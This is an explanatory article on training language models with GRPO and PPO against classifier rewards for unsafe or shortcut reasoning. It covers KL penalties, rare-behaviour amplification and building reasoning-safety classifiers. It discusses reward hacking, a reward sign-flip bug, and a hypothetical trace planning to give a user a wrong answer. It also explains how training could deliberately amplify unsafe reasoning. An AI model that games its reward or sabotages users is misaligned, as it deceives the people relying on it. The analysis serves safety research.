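# Reinforcement learning against classifier rewards for unsafe reasoning in language models

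## How a classifier can reward a model for the way it reasons

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a procedure scores each action with a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more probable. Developers apply this method to large language models late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can reward those steps as well as the answer. This requires a second program, a classifier, that takes the steps as input and returns a number for how safe or careful they look. How does the model change when that number becomes its reward, and in particular, does it start to reason unsafely or carelessly if the reward favours such reasoning?

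A model asked to multiply 41 by 31 might write that 41 times 30 is 1,230, then add another 41 to get 1,271. Or it might write that both numbers end in 1, that the product must be a little over 1,200, and that 1,271 looks about right. Both answers are correct, but a classifier for guesswork should give the first text a low score and the second a high one. If training rewards high scores, the model should guess more often. Arithmetic is a good setting for studying this effect because anyone can check the working, and at least one experiment has rewarded shortcut reasoning in arithmetic.

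### The policy and its reasoning trace

In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the texts the model could write for a given prompt. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, treat each prompt as a state and each complete output as a single action. Under this framing, a worked answer to a multiplication problem is one action with one reward, however many lines of working it contains.

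The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that the model writes before its final answer. A program has to be able to find this text so that a classifier can score it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a template that asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and added a reward for following the format that had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. With these tags, a program can easily extract the trace and pass it to a classifier.

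A developer who wanted a model to guess could also use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make a set of example texts more probable. Here the examples would be traces full of guesswork. The training minimises the average of −ln *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the example output and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to that output. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward for output *y*, over outputs that the model itself has written. Nobody has to write examples, but the training can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally, so rare behaviour is hard to reinforce.

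### One training step

A step begins with sampling. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, 512 in all. Suppose that for 41 times 31 there are only four. A program extracts the four traces, and the classifier returns for each one its estimate of the probability that the trace contains a shortcut: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. (The numbers are invented. Whether such scores deserve trust depends on how somebody built and tested the classifier.)

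The scores are not yet usable as they stand, because 0.6 could be high or low for this prompt. The algorithm therefore computes an advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than one should expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes the expectation from the other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

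Here *G* is the number of responses in the group, *r*ᵢ is the reward of response *i*, *A*ᵢ is its advantage, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The four scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training will make the two traces with more guesswork more probable and the other two less probable.

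Because of the division by the standard deviation, classifier scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 give the same four advantages as scores ten times as far apart, so a small and possibly accidental difference between traces can change the policy as much as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias for questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong, where the small standard deviation makes the advantages larger. It also reports a proposal to drop the division, though this gives less weight to hard questions on which a few responses succeed. If all scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, and the formula needs a small constant in the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) writes as δ, to avoid dividing by zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards correct answers in mathematics, keeps only groups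 with at least one right and one wrong response.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, estimates the expected reward with a separate value model. In the simplest form, the advantage is the reward minus that estimate. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. DeepSeek-AI add that the final reward is hard to predict partway through a long reasoning trace, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

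What remains is the update. A policy gradient method changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Developers would like to make several such changes from the same batch, since sampling is costly, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often led to destructively large updates. Their remedy was to maximise a clipped objective:

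$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The symbols, for a language model, are these:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, π_θ for the policy with those parameters, and π_θold for the policy that wrote the samples.
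- *t* is a position in the text, *a*ₜ the token at that position, and *s*ₜ the prompt plus everything before the token.
- ρₜ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It equals 1 before any change.
- Âₜ is the estimated advantage, and Ê the average over the sampled tokens.
- ε sets the width of the band, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearer end of that range.

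With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token from the most guess-laden trace stops improving the objective once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and lowering the probability of a token from the most careful trace stops helping once it falls to 0.8 times its old value. Because the objective takes the minimum, the clip does not apply when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, and the full loss counts. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

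GRPO normally keeps the clip and changes only the advantage. The clipping range varies widely in practice. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, ε was 10, which lets a token become up to eleven times as probable and removes the lower limit. After each update, the new policy generates more responses and the cycle repeats.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits a single update, but thousands of small updates can still carry a policy a long way. Many recipes therefore charge the policy for its distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the usual objective:

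$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Training looks for the parameters θ that make *J* as large as possible. The outer 𝔼 is an average over the prompts *x* in the data set, and the inner one is an average over the outputs *y* that the current policy writes for a prompt. π_ref is the reference model, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over texts sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

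According to the textbook, the penalty is used because a policy trained only on a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also mentions stability and fluent text as reasons. The penalty is optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit it, the latter to encourage exploration. DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to recent changes in the policy.

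These settings can determine the result of an experiment that rewards unsafe reasoning. If the starting model reasons carefully, a high β keeps it close to that behavior, so a failure to corrupt the model may reflect the penalty more than the model's safety training. If β is near zero, the policy can drift into text that scores well but means very little.

### One number for the whole trace

The classifier normally returns one number for the entire trace, and an implementation applies it at the end of the text. In GRPO, each token of a response then receives the same advantage. Suppose the trace with the 0.8 score contains one sound step ("41 times 30 is 1,230") and then a guess at the rest. Both get an advantage of +1.34. Training can separate them only over many samples, because guesses appear in high-scoring traces more often than sound steps do.

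Training also reinforces any other feature that appears in high-scoring traces, such as brevity or the word "roughly". A process reward model, which scores each step of a trace, would assign credit more precisely, but it requires a judgement about every step.

### What "unsafe reasoning" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different things, and a classifier for one of them may be useless for the others.

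In shortcut reasoning, a model guesses, skips steps or fakes them instead of working the problem out. The guess at 1,271 is an example. It harms nobody, but it can be called unsafe because a model with this habit may be unreliable when more is at stake, or its written reasoning may no longer help people check its answers.

A reasoning trace can be thorough and still contain harmful content, which depends on what a reader can learn from it. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison after going through the recipe in its reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that unsafe behaviour often emerges in intermediate reasoning even when the final answer appears harmless, and *SafeGRPO* (2025) makes a similar point about models that take images as well as text.

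A trace contains harmful intent when it states an aim that the user or the developer would object to. For example, a model might write that it will give the wrong answer to a multiplication so that the user's calculation fails. The plan makes the trace unsafe, even if the arithmetic is correct and the text contains no dangerous information. A text classifier cannot establish whether the stated plan actually determines what the model does next.

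### The sign of the reward

The training procedure is the same whichever of these the classifier detects, and whether the developer wants more of it or less. If *c* is the classifier's score for unsafe reasoning, a reward of +*c* favours unsafe traces and a reward of −*c* favours safe ones. Under GRPO, changing the sign of the reward also changes the sign of every advantage, so the trace with an advantage of +1.34 would instead have −1.34.

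Developers usually reward safe reasoning. DeepSeek-AI trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary. *SafeGRPO* computes separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, using rules instead of a learned classifier. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with harmful prompts and binary safety rewards.

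*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accidental precedent for training a model in the unsafe direction, in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it optimised for negative sentiment. The paper describes the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". This is good evidence that the optimiser follows the reward in either direction, but weaker evidence about present-day models. A model with extensive safety training already writes safe traces most of the time, so a reward for safety has much more to reinforce from the start than a reward for unsafe reasoning.

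### Four possible outcomes

An experiment of this kind needs to measure both the classifier's score, which the training optimises, and the behaviour itself. The behaviour must be measured independently of that classifier, by human readers, a different classifier, or a direct test such as checking whether the steps of a calculation lead to its answer.

| Outcome | In the arithmetic case, with a reward for guesswork |
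|---|---|
| Neither score nor behaviour moves | The model goes on multiplying step by step, and the classifier goes on giving low scores. |
| Both move | The model guesses more, and the scores rise with it. |
| Only the score moves | The scores rise, but the model still works the product out. It may merely have added phrases like "at a guess". |
| Only the behaviour moves | The model guesses more in a form that the classifier misses, perhaps because some other part of the reward favours short answers. |

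Reward hacking means getting reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. In the arithmetic case, a policy hacks the reward if its traces get high scores for guesswork while the policy still works out the product.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate the general problem with a cleaning robot. Its owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, over all possible stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. An imperfect classifier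 will therefore almost always be hackable in principle, but whether a given training run leads to hacking is an empirical question.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter test, which counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward is lower than that of the policy training started from. A policy that adds "at a guess" to unchanged working would not count as hacking, because it guesses no less than before, but its rising score would not be evidence that its reasoning had changed.

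## Theory: when a policy gradient can make a rare behaviour common

A model with thorough safety training may write an unsafe trace only once in several hundred attempts. If a developer rewards unsafe traces and they don't become more frequent, the model may be hard to corrupt, or the algorithm may have had too few unsafe traces to reinforce. Theory helps to distinguish these explanations because it predicts how quickly a rare behaviour should become more common under a given reward, and how common it should become.

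### How the spread of rewards limits the gradient

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy gradient is weak on any prompt for which the model's outputs earn nearly the same reward. Write *V*(*x*; θ) for the expected reward on prompt *x*, with rewards between −1 and 1. Their Theorem 1 is:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\cdot \mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

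The left side is the size of the gradient, or how steeply the expected reward changes with the parameters. On the right, STD is the standard deviation of the reward over everything the model might write for this prompt, and *L* is the length of the output in tokens. The factor γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token.

The gradient is an average over outputs:

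$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[(r(x,y) - V)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first factor in the brackets is the advantage in its simplest form. Language models turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. This keeps the second factor below √2·*L*·γ, however improbable the output is. The gradient therefore cannot exceed that constant times the average distance between reward and expected reward, which is never more than the standard deviation. This argument gives a bound proportional to STD, which is slightly tighter than the theorem's because a number below 1 is smaller than its own 2/3 power. If all the outputs receive the same reward, the gradient is zero whether that reward is high or low.

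The result extends to PPO. The gradient of the clipped objective differs from the plain gradient by at most 12*L*γ/ε times the total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. At the start of each round of updates the two policies are identical, so the same bound holds. GRPO differs because it divides by the standard deviation that makes the gradient small.

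The theorem gives an upper bound, so the gradient must shrink as the rewards converge and their standard deviation falls. A large standard deviation does not guarantee a large gradient, and the constants in the bound are far too large for a numerical prediction.

### What happened in the experiments

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by present standards, using GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation data sets. In three of the data sets, many prompts had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero, and PPO raised the reward on those prompts very little. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

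Sampling more outputs to find good ones would not have solved the problem with PPO. The researchers tested this on classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example, then rewarded one label with 1 and all others with −1. When the rewarded label was not among the earlier ones, reinforcement learning with the exact gradient still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached one quickly.

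They say to expect this in two situations. One is a task whose text looks unlike the pretraining data, which was the problem with NarrativeQA. The other is an attempt to reverse an existing behaviour, which is what rewarding a safety-trained model for unsafe reasoning tries to do.

### A behaviour that appears in 0.4% of outputs

Suppose a model writes an unsafe trace for a given prompt with probability *p* = 0.004, and a classifier returns 1 for an unsafe trace and 0 for a safe one. Suppose also that a single logit θ controls whether the trace is unsafe, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The expected reward is *p*, and its gradient with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*).

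At 0.4% this gradient is 0.00398, and at 50% it is 0.25, about 63 times larger. (The standard deviation at 0.4% is 0.063, and its 2/3 power is 0.16, so even before the constants the theorem's bound is some forty times looser than the truth.)

Progress is slowest at the beginning. Under plain gradient ascent with small steps, the time from *p*₀ to 50% is 1/*p*₀ − 1/(1 − *p*₀) + 2 ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀), in units set by the learning rate. Starting from 0.4%, this is about 260 units, and the first doubling, to 0.8%, takes 126 of them. A run could use nearly half of the training it needs to reach 50% while the behaviour's probability is still below 1%. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a related result for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each output. With a suitable reward, the time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount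 grows no faster than one over the initial probability of a sufficiently good output.

Real training must also estimate the gradient from samples. A group of 16 responses contains at least one unsafe trace with probability 1 − 0.996¹⁶, or about 6%. In the other 94% of groups, all rewards are zero, and so are all advantages. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and give their frequency as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* for groups of size *G*. Silent groups are also common at the other extreme, when a policy rewarded for safety answers nearly every prompt safely.

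They also show that when *k* of the *G* responses earn the reward, the strength of the GRPO update is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For one unsafe trace among 16, this is 0.24, nearly half the maximum of 0.5. GRPO's updates towards a rare behaviour are therefore infrequent but strong. Averaged over all groups, including those that produce no update, the strength is about 0.015 for a behaviour at 0.4% and 0.48 for one at 50%. The gap is then a factor of about 32 instead of 63. Very large groups would reduce it to 8, but by Bay and Yearick's formula, getting the average update within 5% of that limit takes more than 600 responses per prompt, and they note that the formula underestimates the number needed for rare behaviours. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that produce no update and samples more prompts until the batch is full of useful groups,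 which requires more sampling overall.

Whether a rate of 0.4% is too low for training to reinforce the behaviour depends on the size of the run and on how the behaviour is distributed across prompts. A step with 512 responses, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, would contain about two unsafe traces, and a thousand such steps would contain about two thousand. An average of 0.4% might also mean 4% on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, in which case almost half of the groups for that tenth would contain an unsafe trace. Since all prompts share the model's parameters, behaviour that becomes more common on some prompts may also become more common on others. The single-logit calculation does not include this effect.

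### Why a warm start works

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the target behaviour pushes the model towards that behaviour most strongly when it is rarest. In the single-logit case the loss is −ln *p*, which pushes θ upward with strength 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.4% this is 0.996, or 250 times the policy gradient. Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for linear models, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/STD², while supervised fine-tuning needs time proportional only to ln(1/STD).

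A warm start uses this difference, and it need not raise the behaviour's rate by much. By the formula above, gradient ascent takes about 25 units of time to go from 5% to 50%, a tenth of the time it takes to reach 50% from 0.4%.

The experiments on NarrativeQA are consistent with this. PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10 with default settings, and a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output all failed to improve it. With supervised fine-tuning first, PPO reached 0.54. The researchers then cut the supervised phase to 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps. On some but not all of the data sets, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it obtained after the full supervised phase.

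A warm start, though, changes what a study of safety training measures. Fine-tuning a model on unsafe traces undoes part of its safety training before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning then makes unsafe reasoning common, it has amplified behaviour that the fine-tuning introduced, and it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning could have made that reasoning common starting from the original 0.4%.

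### How far the KL penalty lets the policy move

Suppose instead that training runs until it finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty of weight β. For a fixed prompt, one can take the derivative of the penalised objective with respect to each probability π(*y*), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets this out in a few lines:

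$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, every unsafe trace gains a factor of e^(1/β) and every safe trace keeps its weight. The odds of unsafe reasoning are therefore the original odds times e^(1/β):

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

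GRPO has a different optimum because it divides by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) showed that this replaces the exponent 1/β with 1/(β√(*p*(1 − *p*) + δ)), where *p* is the current rate and δ is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. When a behaviour is rare, the square root is small and the exponent is large, so the same β constrains the policy much less. The table applies both formulas to a starting rate of 0.4%. The last column gives the lowest rate at which GRPO would settle, ignoring δ.

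| β | Optimum for the plain reward | Resting point under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | about 27% |
| 0.2 | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | nearly 100% |

At β = 1 and β = 0.5, GRPO also has resting points close to 100%, which a policy could reach through very large updates. Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that the algorithm has the exact value of *p*, but 16 samples give a very poor estimate of a rate of 0.4%. I would treat the last column as a reason to avoid applying the plain formula to GRPO, not as a forecast.

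The starting rate matters as much as the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reaching a rate of 90% takes a β of 0.45 when starting from 50%, but 0.23 when starting from 10%. Starting from 0.4%, it takes a β of 0.13. If two models train with the same β and only one becomes unsafe, the reason may be that their starting rates differed, which a few hundred samples would have revealed before training.

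An optimum is also not a prediction for a short run. In the single-logit case, with θ₀ as the starting logit, the gradient of the penalised objective is

$$p(1-p)\left[1 - \beta(\theta - \theta_0)\right]$$

The bracket reaches zero at the optimum, where θ has risen by 1/β. At the start it equals 1 for any β, so the penalty doesn't affect the first steps, and *p*(1 − *p*) alone determines their size. With β = 0.1, a run can end with *p* at 0.8% even though the optimum is 99%. More steps or a warm start might help such a run, but lowering β would make little difference.

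A very low β can make the policy's outputs less varied. The optimal policy keeps the original relative probabilities of all unsafe traces, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman argues that training then tends to settle on a few outputs that reliably earn the reward. In his toy model with 27 possible sequences, 9 of which earn the reward, the entropy of the policy (a measure of its variety) fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 as β decreased. A policy that has learned one stock phrase that the classifier rewards would show similarly little variety.

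### Does reinforcement learning create behaviour or amplify it?

The formula for the optimum multiplies the probabilities the reference model assigns. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes that training of this kind cannot produce an output to which the reference gives probability zero, and so does not extend a model's capabilities. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because softmax gives every text a nonzero probability. In practice, the behaviour must be probable enough for sampling to find it.

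Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and uses pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models beat their base models when *k* is small, but that the base models catch up or do better when *k* is large. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched GRPO's single-answer results by using a better method of sampling from the base model, without further training. In a smaller test, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Mroueh's own experiment is consistent with these results. GRPO raised a small model's average success on school mathematics problems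 from 21% to 37.5%, but in the examples he followed, problems with an initial success rate of zero hardly improved.

By contrast, in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts per problem, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, but a low success rate is a strained explanation for failure across the whole family, and I find it hard to call this result mere amplification. Even the paper with the 29 problems reports a modest real gain in reasoning after 2,000 further steps.

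Two surveys leave open whether reinforcement learning only amplifies abilities a model already has or can also add new ones. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) associates amplification with easy benchmarks and coarse rewards for the final outcome, and new abilities with training that deliberately manages exploration. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities and may add new ones near the edge of the model's competence.

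The dispute matters less for shortcut reasoning than it might seem, because both camps agree that reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour the model can already produce. A behaviour with a rate of 0.4% appears at least once in 128 samples about 40% of the time, and at least once in a thousand samples about 98% of the time, so it meets this debate's standard for something the model can already do. The disagreement would matter for a behaviour such as a sustained plan to deceive the user, if the model never writes one however many samples are drawn. Even then, the analogy with mathematics is loose, because a safety-trained model can probably write such a plan but is very unlikely to, whereas a model that fails a puzzle may lack the skill.

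### When the reward is a probability instead of 0 or 1

So far the classifier has returned either 0 or 1. If it returns a probability instead, as in the multiplication example, safe traces no longer all score zero. One might score 0.03 and another 0.05, so almost every group contributes a gradient.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a small difference between safe traces can have a large effect on training. Suppose that fifteen safe traces score 0.03 and a sixteenth, equally safe, scores 0.05 because it contains the word "roughly". Its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. An unsafe trace that scored 1 among fifteen zeros would get the same advantage. At a base rate of 0.4%, about 94% of groups contain no unsafe trace, and every one of them pushes the policy toward whatever wording happens to raise the score. Without the division by the standard deviation,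 the push from "roughly" would be one-fiftieth as strong as the push from the unsafe trace.

Several papers examine this effect in other settings. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, the division preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and variety of responses when the reward was a noisy learned score, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

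The worst documented case comes from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), where language models learn to recommend items and the reward is the fraction of people who named an item. If only one list in a group gets a nonzero reward, its advantage is the same whether that reward reflects a single vote out of 40 or a unanimous choice. One run with such rewards diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on length, did not diverge.

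A low β has a similar effect on the optimum itself. If two traces' scores differ by 0.02, their relative probability changes by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.01.

A graded score might still work when a verdict does not. If slightly careless traces score slightly higher than careful ones, the policy can move toward carelessness in small steps without first producing a fully unsafe trace. Whether it does depends on what the small differences in score reflect, and a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to that. In their 2025 experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, Razin and colleagues used a policy gradient method without the division. The variance of the reward on the model's own outputs had a correlation of 0.98 with how much that reward rose in the first epoch. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them nearly equal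 scores, and the policy learned more slowly from it than from less accurate ones. Reward models that were accurate on other models' text, but less so on the policy's own, tended to cause reward hacking. A classifier that separates safe from unsafe traces in a benchmark could fail in the same way on the policy's own traces, which are mostly safe.

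## Building a classifier of reasoning safety and testing it

A developer builds a classifier for reasoning traces by collecting traces, asking people or other models to label them, and training a model to predict the labels. The classifier can be small, like the one in the experiment on shortcut arithmetic, which was based on BERT, a language model from 2018. For harmful content, developers more often use a guard model, a language model trained to read a text and output "safe" or "unsafe". Both kinds learn any mistakes in the labels.

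### Who labels the traces, and by what definition

Human labels are expensive because traces are long. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, report that traces can exceed 3,000 tokens, while ordinary question-and-answer safety data stays below about 500 tokens per text. They therefore had three language models (Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Gemma-3-27B) label their 7,000 training traces and took the majority verdict. Human experts decided only when all three models disagreed, which cut their share of the work to about 3%. On a pilot set that people had also labelled, this procedure matched the human label more than 92% of the time.

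A majority vote helps only to the extent that the labellers make different mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. If they all err on the same traces, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and checking for disagreement won't reveal the errors because every vote is unanimous.

The labellers also need a definition of safe reasoning. Li and colleagues use three levels. A trace scores 0 (safe) if it poses no risk of misuse, 0.5 (potentially harmful) if it hints at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out, and 1 (harmful) if it contains usable instructions. A remark that building a bomb involves getting explosive materials ready would score 0.5, but it might count as safe under another definition.

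How much the definition matters is visible in a test with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Li and colleagues had it judge the same traces under two sets of instructions, those of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 and their own. They measured the result by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that get flagged):

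$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With the new instructions, GPT-4o's F1 on traces from openly available models rose from 76.0% to 87.8%. The instructions also prescribe a step-by-step analysis, so the definition may not account for the whole gain. Gemma-3's F1 fell from 81.6% to 73.7% with the same instructions. Still, two classifiers may score ten points apart only because one of them applies a different definition from the people who labelled the test data.

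ReasoningShield is a pair of guard models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned them on about 4,000 traces with unanimous labels. They then used about 3,000 disputed traces for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a correct analysis to an incorrect one. For the test, three human researchers labelled 2,200 traces. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test excludes traces that all three labelled differently, so it lacks some of the hardest cases.

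The larger ReasoningShield model reached an F1 of 91.8% on traces from open models and 81.4% on traces from four commercial models that contributed nothing to its training data. Llama Guard 4 scored 56.2% and 33.7% respectively. ReasoningShield's lead is impressive for a model of its size, but the ten-point drop on unfamiliar models is a concern for reinforcement learning, because the policy's writing changes throughout training and may look less and less like the classifier's training data.

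Labels for shortcut reasoning can depend less on opinion because a program can check, for example, every written step of a multiplication. Someone must still decide which omissions count as shortcuts, since a competent person would not write out every carry.

### What the classifier reads

A developer can give the classifier any combination of the prompt, the trace and the answer. ReasoningShield receives only the prompt and the trace. Li and colleagues left out the answer because a trace may describe a harmful method and still end in a refusal, and existing guard models tend to miss the method when the conclusion is safe. In their pilot study, all six moderation tools did worse on traces than on answers from each of three commercial models. On text from Grok-3, for example, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 44.7% on answers and 29.3% on traces.

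Rewarding the whole response can lead to the same error. If the guard model classifies a response as safe because it ends in a refusal, training may reinforce everything in the response, including a poison recipe in the reasoning.

The prompt is harder to leave out, because a list of medicines and doses may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. But the classifier can also use the prompt as a shortcut, since harmful questions produce most of the unsafe traces. This shortcut raises accuracy on a benchmark but is useless in GRPO, where all the responses in a group share a prompt and a classifier that judged only by the prompt would give them the same score. Training needs a classifier that can rank different traces for the same prompt, which F1 over a mixture of prompts does not measure.

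### Turning the verdict into a reward

A guard model's output is a word, but it assigns a probability to each possible word before it outputs one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, turned these probabilities into a reward. Their own method uses a guard model only to filter the examples for supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, by GRPO with this reward:

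$$r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) = \frac{p_\varphi(\text{safe}\mid x,y)}{p_\varphi(\text{safe}\mid x,y) + p_\varphi(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, and *p*_φ the guard model's probability for each verdict. If the guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words, the reward is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8, which leaves out the other words. A developer who wanted unsafe responses could use 1 minus this reward, here 0.2.

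Lee and colleagues added a format reward for correct use of the reasoning tags, sampled eight responses per prompt and set the KL weight β to 0.04.

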